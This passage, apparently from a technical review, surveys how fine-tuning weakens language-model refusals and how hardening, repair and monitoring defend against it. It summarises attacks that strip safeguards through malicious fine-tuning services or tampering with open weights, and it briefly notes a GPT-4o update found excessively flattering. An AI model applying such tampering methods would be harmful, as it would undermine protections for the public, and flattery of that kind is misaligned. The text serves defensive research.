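# Hardening, repair and monitoring as defenses for AI models that others will modify

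## Models that others modify, and the three places to defend them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use these closed models only through an interface (an API). In both cases, other people often train the model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its safeguards, meaning anything that stops it from giving harmful help. Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs) that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not.

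Modified models are common. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models given additional pretraining. These modified copies are called derivatives, and the developer of the original usually has no say in what happens to them.

There are three main ways to protect a model that others will modify. A developer can harden it before release, someone can repair it after a modification, and whoever runs it can monitor it in use.

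### How a model comes to refuse, and why it can stop

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Most of the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones, come from this stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given and does not reliably refuse any kind of request. In the second stage, refusal training, the developer trains the model on sample conversations, and then on human judgments of which answers are better, until it helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Most of the knowledge from pretraining remains in the model afterwards.

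Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example i consists of a standing instruction sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the answer aᵢ that the model ought to give. If θ stands for the existing weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the wanted answer. The sum covers only the new examples. If they are all discharge notes, a change that improves the notes scores the same whether or not it also damages the refusals.

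Adjusting every weight takes expensive hardware, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 32, the add-on has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a compressed variant of LoRA, also with r = 32, at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. The team trained a model of eight billion weights on 14,479 physician letters in about 58 hours using two graphics cards, which a hospital department or a determined individual can afford.

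*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) was the first to report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The team fine-tuned an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary dataset, did slightly less damage. More aggressive training settings generally made the loss worse, but careless settings cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama runs followed Meta's official recipe.

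This unintended loss is safety drift. (Some authors use the term more widely: Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also count a model that starts refusing innocent requests.)

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes without testing either. The model might forget its refusal training as new training overwrites it, or training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. Three years later, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the forgetting explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They built a probe for each of eight chat models, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of these models. If fine-tuning erased the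 distinction, the probes should have failed on the versions that refused less.

At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held. So the information that a request is harmful survives, but the step from that information to a refusal weakens. Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information the activations carry, which may differ from what the model uses.

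*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their untrained counterparts and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal opens with words such as "I cannot". Further training that changes how answers begin can therefore undo much of the safety training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal behavior is disproportionately located in certain layers of the network, which may also make it easier to disrupt.

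Harmless data don't always weaken refusals. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on 1,600 examples of general instructions was often enough to weaken them, whereas training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left them intact. One model still lost refusals after training on the mathematics problems, so a dataset's subject alone is not enough to judge it safe.

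### When a defense acts, and who must cooperate

Two questions separate the three defenses: when does it act, and who has to cooperate for it to act?

Hardening is work the developer does before release so that safeguards survive later modification. It might mean a special form of safety training, or leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The developer doesn't need anyone else's cooperation, because any protection hardening provides is already in the weights when others obtain them.

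Repair means changing a model's weights after fine-tuning to restore its safeguards. Someone who holds the modified weights has to want this done. Monitoring checks prompts, outputs or activations while the model runs, and blocks or reports what looks harmful. It protects people only while the model's operator keeps it on.

A fourth place to intervene is the training run itself, but only whoever runs the fine-tuning can screen the examples, mix in safety data or limit how far the weights move.

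Surveys of the field classify defenses a little differently. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues do the same but exclude defenses that act only at run time. This classification suits a study of training but covers little of what happens when a model is in use, which is when monitoring takes place.

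Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TamperBench*, a test suite for tampering, that defenses during and after fine-tuning require central control over the fine-tuning, and so are mainly for commercial services. This is right when the user is an adversary, but it seems too strong when the user means well. Whether the person who controls the fine-tuning is willing to apply a defense matters more than whether that control is central. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers has enough control to repair the result, if it knows that a repair is needed.

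### Four people who might end up with a weakened model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what access they have and how much effort they will put in. Four threat models cover most cases.

*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes good-faith fine-tuning at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau, a Swiss hospital with 500 beds. The researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B on the hospital's own records, with between 1,028 and 1,920 training cases for each of three reasons for admission. They ran everything on the hospital's secure machines because privacy law makes it hard to send patient data to an outside company. In a careful evaluation, nine physicians rated the notes, and four others did no better than chance at telling them from notes written by human doctors. But every measure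 concerned the quality of the notes, so the evaluation would not have shown whether the model had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

That may not matter much for a tool that only drafts discharge notes for doctors, but it matters more for an assistant that answers open questions. *SafeTune* (2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant whose refusal rate on harmful test requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on 8,000 consultations, while its accuracy on medical questions barely changed. This is the easiest of the four cases to defend, because the hospital would accept any defense it was offered. The hospital can also include safety examples in its training data. Among the medical models in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), fine-tuning made one safer, and that model's training data included such examples. But it was compared with a base model, so the result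 is better evidence that safety examples can add safeguards than that they preserve existing ones.

A dishonest customer uses a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the provider trains and runs the resulting model. The customer never has access to the weights and has to get past the provider's checks. Qi and colleagues tested this attack in 2023. For less than $0.20 in fees, they removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and OpenAI's screening of uploaded data did not stop them. They told OpenAI before publishing. Huang and colleagues point out that a less obvious motive is to get the provider into legal trouble, since the harmful answers come from the provider's own servers. They think customers who upload harmful examples by accident are more common, and a provider may find it hard to distinguish them from dishonest ones.

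Someone who downloads an open model's weights to strip its safeguards has complete access, unlimited attempts and no provider watching. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 by at least 1,055 publishers, 61% of whom had posted only one. The count is of entries on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, but it shows the order of magnitude.

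An ordinary user downloads a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. That user needs no skill and does no work to remove them. 10a Labs found 8,164 repackaged copies of stripped models, many of them in compressed formats that run on a home computer. Most distributors of these copies did not strip the models themselves, and only 24% of the original publishers also redistribute. The purpose is not always bad. Of 1,643 software projects that 10a Labs found using stripped models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

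In this last case, hardening has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to publish a stripped model, or at least delay that person long enough to matter. Suppose that hardening makes a model's safeguards a hundred times as much work to remove. That would defeat most people who try it alone, but it would no longer help once one capable person had removed the safeguards and shared the result, because everyone else could download the stripped copy.

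### Three settings

The available defenses depend on who holds the weights and whose computers run the model. Of the three defenses, only hardening can apply in every setting, because it is built into the weights.

| Setting | Who controls the fine-tuning | Who can repair the result | Who can monitor it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with a fine-tuning service | The provider | The provider | The provider | Yes |
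| Open weights, run by a hosting company | The host or its customer | Whoever holds the modified weights | The host | No, though the host can stop serving it |
| Open weights, run by the user | The user, or an earlier modifier | The user | The user | No |

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the findings of Qi and colleagues, concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models "closer to that of open models", and advises policymakers to worry less about the distinction. That is fair for refusals built into the weights, but it understates the defenses a provider still has when those refusals fail. The provider can read the uploaded data, test the finished model, watch its outputs and close the account.

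The provider of a closed model can also withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. If it stopped offering the model, the downloaded copies would remain. The paper also notes that users can trivially disable filters that a developer ships with open weights.

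Hosting companies fall in between. A host runs other people's open-weight models on its own machines, so it can filter inputs and outputs and refuse to serve a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards. Whether it does so depends on its commercial interests and the laws that apply to it. 10a Labs describes one host that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it. Customers who dislike a stricter host's filters can switch to another host, or download the weights and run them at home.

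### Three things that every test has to measure

A claim that a defense works needs three quantities behind it, namely harmfulness, utility and attacker effort. Published results often lack one of them.

Harmfulness is how fully a model complies with harmful test requests, as rated by a judge that is usually another model. Scales vary between papers. Qi and colleagues report an average from 1 to 5 and the share of answers rated 5. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that takes account of how specific and convincing an answer is. According to Huang and colleagues, other groups report the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags, or search the text for stock refusal phrases. A "harmfulness score of 2" can't be interpreted without its scale, and even with the scale an average can mislead. After the pass over Alpaca, Llama averaged 1.79 out of 5, although about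 one answer in six received the worst possible rating.

Utility is how well the model still does its ordinary work. Unless utility is measured, a broken model can be mistaken for a dangerous one. When Hossain and colleagues let their search maximize harmfulness with no other constraint, Qwen3-8B scored as harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies readily but probably gives little useful help. They therefore count tampering as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score. The same check applies to defenses, because a model can be safe simply because it is bad at everything. Utility includes both general ability and performance on the task for which someone fine-tuned the model. The hospital, for example, can't use a repair that restores the model's refusals but ruins its discharge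 notes.

Attacker effort covers the number of training steps, examples and separate attempts, and the money spent. Of the three, it is the easiest to leave out, and leaving it out perhaps misleads readers most. Hossain and colleagues tested a hardening method called Booster on Qwen3-8B. Against a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data, Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82. Both measurements are correct. The low score might be relevant to a customer who can get only a few harmful examples past a provider, but it is nearly worthless for predicting what happens to public weights. Testers should also report how many configurations they tried, since anyone with a copy of the weights can keep trying until one works.

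For each of the four people above, which defense still holds given the effort that person is willing to make, how much does it reduce the model's utility, and does anyone who could apply it have a reason to?

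## Safety training designed to survive later fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights θ to make L(θ) small, where L is a loss that is low when the model behaves safely. That goal covers only the model as released. In hardening, the developer wants L(attack(θ)) to be small, where attack(θ) is the weights after someone else has trained the model further. Nobody can know the attack in advance, so every hardening method needs some substitute for it.

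Hardening also differs from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Most unlearning methods, too, optimize the model only as it stands at release. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing material at release did not stop a model from learning it later. They used unlearning methods on a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to suppress in advance a set of facts about 20 invented authors that it had never seen. Then they fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model reproduces more of a text. The score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU, an unlearning method that misdirects the model's internal representations of unwanted material, and from 0.112 to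 0.326 with another method, NPO.

### Training against simulated attacks

The most direct substitute for an unknown attack is a simulated one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this TAR (tampering attack resistance). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. Then the developer copies the weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps as an attacker might, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The developer uses that measurement to adjust the original weights, discards the copy and starts again. In the main experiments the team repeated this cycle 750 times. The full objective is:

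min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over attacks drawn from a training set of attacks, and L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The second term, which preserves utility, combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before this training began. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. Tracing exactly how a change in the original weights carries through 64 steps of training would be impractical, so the method computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights as an approximation.

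The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then came down again, so an attacker who kept training would have been set back very little. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, and this eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

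WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After TAR it answered 28.1% correctly, and it averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. RMU lowered accuracy almost as much, to 31.2%, but accuracy averaged 64.9% after the attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

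TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, harmful test prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also lowered a rating of conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Its protection was uneven against LoRA and some training settings unlike those Tamirisa and colleagues had simulated, though they expected later work to fix this easily.

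### Making harmful updates less effective

Two other methods, Vaccine and Booster, address the narrower case in which a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads data containing some harmful examples. *Vaccine* (2024) describes itself as the first defense against harmful fine-tuning. Its premise is that harmful data shift the model's internal representations until its refusals no longer work, so the developer trains the model to tolerate such shifts.

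*Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a later variant, explains the procedure. At each training step, the developer runs the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers and uses the gradient to find a worst-case disturbance to the activations of every layer. The developer then runs the model again with that disturbance added and trains it to give the safe answer anyway. Storing disturbances for every layer takes extra memory, so Targeted Vaccine disturbs only some layers.

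Vaccine never uses examples of harmful answers, which limits what the model can be prepared for. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, use them to simulate a single step of harmful training. With w for the weights, they minimize:

f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and h is the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model learns to produce them. The second h is the same loss after one step of size α in the direction that reduces it fastest. The bracket is therefore how much the model would learn from one step of harmful training, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. TAR trains the model to be safe at the end of a simulated attack, whereas Booster reduces how much the model learns from each harmful step.

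The main test used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 90% from a sentiment-classification task and 10% harmful. A moderation model then flagged 33.7% of Llama's answers to harmful requests when it had received ordinary safety training, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. Accuracy on the sentiment task was about 93% in all three cases. Hardening took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary safety training, but a provider has to do it only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards. Fifty harmful examples were enough to simulate the attack.

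Booster's protection weakened as the harmful data increased. The moderation model flagged 25.5% of answers when 20% of the examples were harmful, and 50.9% when there were 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Huang and colleagues call this a common weakness of defenses at this stage. Booster was also sensitive to its settings. With λ at 100 instead of 5, the flagged share was 77.2%, far higher than with no defense.

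### Making harmful training damage the whole model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that slowing attackers down is not enough, because a stronger attack can still succeed. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make a successful attack useless by causing harmful training to ruin the model's other abilities.

Suppose g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's training step changes the weights by −ηg_a, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on harmless examples by −η(g_a · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the harmless loss goes up and the model gets worse at ordinary work. SEAM therefore includes the loss

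L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

which is lowest, at −1, when the gradients are exactly opposed. The full objective is L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd. Minimizing L_ul raises the model's initial loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and without it the model's general performance fell close to guessing. Minimizing L_sd exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. The team estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights, although including this term still makes training about three times as long.

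Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on four general benchmarks only from 51.6% to 50.8%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked about as well as on the original model. To test whether the protection extended to unfamiliar harmful content, the team hardened the model using seven categories and attacked it using seven others. The table shows the results for five attacks of increasing intensity. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the answers, from 0% to 100%.

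| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General accuracy, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general accuracy is above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison achieved this. However, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded by the same criterion, with a harmfulness of 11.7% and almost no loss of accuracy. The breach is small, but it came from the attack least likely to trigger the model's self-destruction.

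Destroying the model is also a limited deterrent when the weights are public. An attacker who ruins one copy loses only one training run and can download another copy to try different settings. The defense therefore depends on whether any settings remove the safeguards and leave the abilities intact. The team tried several attacks adapted to SEAM without success, but they did not test attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving general ability, which they leave to future research.

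### Blocking the acquisition of a capability

Gradient sealing, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to block the gradients through which a model would learn forbidden material. Many units in a language model work as gates, which take a number u and output φ(u), where φ is nearly flat when u is very negative. The gradient that reaches a gate's weights is proportional to the slope φ′(u), so if u is far enough below zero, fine-tuning hardly changes those weights.

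The developer first has to find out which gates matter. To do so, the developer briefly fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and notes the gates whose inputs rise most. Then the developer goes back to the original weights and trains them with the loss

L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)²

over those gates and that sample, where τ is a negative threshold. The loss is zero once u falls below τ. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers at release and preserve ordinary abilities.

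An experiment on Qwen3.5-2B suggests why safety training designed to survive fine-tuning could work and why it might not be enough. The team used a throwaway copy of the model to pick the 10% of channels most involved in learning the forbidden facts, then blocked all updates through those channels during a real fine-tuning run. The model learned 24% less, a bigger reduction than when they blocked the same number of channels at random. But about three quarters of the learning still happened, and it must have gone through other channels.

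Results on the invented authors varied widely between models. Li and colleagues report the highest extraction score that an attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's utility. When the attacker's facts differed from the developer's sample, sealing reduced this score from 50.1% to 27.9% on Llama-3.2-1B. It made almost no difference on Qwen3.5-9B (98.5% without the defense, 98.4% with it), and on Llama-3.1-8B it raised the score from 53.7% to 86.2%. Sealing ranks first or second among the defenses in most comparisons, as Li and colleagues emphasize, but on the larger models even the best defense could provide almost no protection.

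The method looked better at stopping a model from relearning dangerous knowledge that had been removed. In a test on Zephyr-7B, the defended model's biosecurity accuracy was 34.1% late in an attack of 150 training updates, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. RMU, which has no sealing step, scored 34.8% in the same test, so most of the protection did not depend on sealing.

### TamperBench's results

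Each of these teams chose its own attacks, models and scales. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on different defenses. They began with 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR, for which they used the weights the defenses' developers had published.

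The nine tampering threats were two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's internal representations while it runs. For every combination of a model and a fine-tuning threat, the team made 40 attempts with different training settings, none longer than 1,024 steps. They kept the most harmful of the attempts that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%, which is close to what someone with a copy of the weights would do. The attack on internal representations was too resource-intensive to repeat in this way.

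All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Some smaller models scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were lower in quality, but they refused about as rarely. Larger size gave no protection in preliminary tests, where Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

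TAR did best of the five hardened models, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 0.24. TAR's refusals lasted longer than the other models'. After malicious tampering, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues used a different automated judge, TAR's average score across malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR might therefore well stop an attacker who tries one method, but probably not one who tries them all, and in both cases the attacker is left with a much less capable model.

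Fine-tuning on harmless data, 1,350 passages from a collection of books, also made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 across the two forms of harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A hardened version called CRL, trained to group its representations of harmful requests together, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning but still 0.85 after the malicious attacks. These averages probably overstate the danger to an honest user, because they come from the most harmful of 40 attempts, while an honest user would choose settings for performance on the task.

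The team also applied seven hardening methods themselves to each of three models: Llama-3-8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B. On the Instruct version and Qwen3-8B, four of the methods (Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune) finished within 0.04 of the undefended average for malicious attacks. SDD relies on the same basic idea as SEAM, that harmful fine-tuning should degrade general ability. TamperBench did not include SEAM or gradient sealing, so SDD's failure is only indirect evidence about SEAM. RSN-Tune was meant to withstand harmless fine-tuning, but the team found no evidence that it did, even when they ran the original code.

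Targeted Vaccine lowered MMLU-Pro scores on the two Llama models from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Its designers had measured utility only after fine-tuning on a specific task, and may not have intended the model to work well before that fine-tuning. TAR reduced average harmfulness after attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

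The team checked most of the methods under conditions closer to those of the original papers, which makes faulty reimplementation a less likely explanation for these results. Booster, for instance, reduced harmfulness on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03 against an attack that did little damage even without the defense. This suggests that Booster works as described but fails against stronger attacks. A more serious limitation is that the experiments cover only refusals, and not the restriction of dangerous knowledge, where TAR had its best results.

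### Is hardening better suited to fine-tuning services?

If hardening works against weak attacks but fails against strong ones, it might suit a fine-tuning service better than an open-weight release, because a provider can limit how long a customer trains a model and on what data. Vaccine and Booster were meant for such services. In slides on Booster, Huang (2025) assumes that the provider controls both the safety training and the customer's fine-tuning. TAR, SEAM and gradient sealing are meant for the harder case, in which the attacker has the weights.

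TamperBench tested Booster against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, as part of a wider experiment that gives some support to this inference. The researchers searched for the strongest attack within those limits on each undefended model, tuned the defenses against it, and then searched again for the strongest attack on each hardened model. Tuned Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every combination of model and defense failed against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning.

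Hardening can therefore help a service, but the benefit depends heavily on the model, so a provider would have to measure it on its own model. The experiment's limits are also strict. A customer may have good reasons to train for much longer than 64 steps, and harmful data will stay near 2% only if the provider's screening catches most of the rest. Booster's own results with 2,500 examples show how quickly protection can fade when a customer uploads more data. Hardening suits a service better mainly because other controls keep the attack weak, and a provider would still need those controls.

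Utility loss is a problem in both settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 after tuning. A provider could limit this loss to customers who fine-tune by using the hardened model only as their starting point and serving the ordinary model to everyone else, but a developer who releases a single set of weights imposes the loss on every user.

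A defense that survives only mild fine-tuning could still help people who fine-tune open weights in good faith. A hospital that trains a model on its own records, for example, isn't searching for settings that break the safeguards. CRL's reduction from 0.35 to 0.26 is a modest example of such a benefit. For this group, the relevant tradeoff is lost utility, and the CRL model scored about the same on MMLU-Pro as the undefended model.

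### Claimed and measured durability

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps. One step usually processes a whole batch of examples. At TamperBench's batch size of 16, 8,000 examples amount to 500 steps. Part of the reported gap may therefore come from comparing examples with steps.

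Most of the methods described here are claimed to resist only limited fine-tuning. The default attack lasted 500 steps in TAR's tests and 250 in SEAM's, and the test of gradient sealing on dangerous knowledge lasted 150. Booster's main test was longer, at about 2,000 steps, but 90% of the data were harmless. TamperBench's attackers defeated Booster in at most 1,024 steps because they could use purely harmful data and search for good settings.

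The results for RMU illustrate how much the choice of attack matters. Undefended models scored 65% to 71% on biosecurity questions in tests by both Tamirisa and colleagues and Li and colleagues. After the attacks, models defended with RMU scored 64.9% in the tests by Tamirisa's team and 34.8% in those by Li's team. Someone who read only the paper by Li's team could reasonably conclude that RMU is durable. Different base models may explain some of the gap, but Tamirisa's team averaged over 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, while Li's team used a single gentler attack.

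Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks to their test collection as they found ones that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This was good practice and improved TAR, but it also means that the final version had already been fixed against some of the attacks used to evaluate it, whereas an outside tester starts with different ones. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state, and advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threat models that they have tested rigorously. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to get around its safeguards, so even resistance to every kind of fine-tuning would leave a gap.

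Huang and colleagues acknowledge that outside tests have broken TAR and a related method, but they call these failures corner cases and argue that research should continue. That description seems too generous after TamperBench, where ordinary harmful fine-tuning with a search over settings was enough to break such defenses.

A safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim, they say, is to make this sufficiently onerous. Some would-be attackers have little skill or patience, and will give up if their first attempt fails or produces a model that no longer works well. TAR's lower average across attacks, under TamperBench's second judge, is the kind of improvement that would stop some of them.

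How much this is worth depends on how hard the extra effort is for whoever modifies the model. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, computing isn't much of an obstacle. They consider it unclear whether finding suitable data is a meaningful bottleneck. People who download a copy with the safeguards already removed need neither the computing nor the data.

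The developer also has to weigh the extra work hardening creates for attackers against the utility it takes from legitimate users. An attacker only has to do the few extra training runs once, while the lost utility affects everyone who uses the model for as long as they use it. If hardening reduces accuracy from 0.45 to 0.18, as TAR did on MMLU-Pro, most users will choose an unhardened model from another developer, and attackers can do the same.

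## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge, so anyone who removes the refusals can recover it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. The two models may look alike to a user, since neither gives a useful answer, but fine-tuning away the refusals should recover little dangerous knowledge from the filtered model.

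The case for filtering as a defense against tampering has three premises:

1. Fine-tuning easily uncovers knowledge that a model has but withholds.
2. If a model never acquired the knowledge, someone has to teach it.
3. Teaching takes much more data and computing than uncovering.

If all three are true, a filtered model should resist tampering better than a model that learned the material and then received safety training.

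There is strong evidence that suppressed knowledge is easy to uncover. For example, the unlearning method RMU lost most of its effect in the attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues. Knowledge that a model lacks has to be taught, almost by definition, although the model may be able to work some of it out from related material. Most of the disagreement about filtering is over how hard that teaching is, which is an empirical question.

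### A two-stage filter and its cost

The fullest public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the same design and settings but different data. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific and instructional text. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining.

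The filter targeted the knowledge that WMDP's biosecurity questions test. Its first stage checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the web documents, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents selected which of the rest to discard.

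Matching words takes so little computing that the classifier accounts for most of the computing used to read the documents. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. In a test set, the term list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, which is why the classifier is useful.

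O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter discarded every document the term list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter handled the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 5.0%.

### What the filtered models knew

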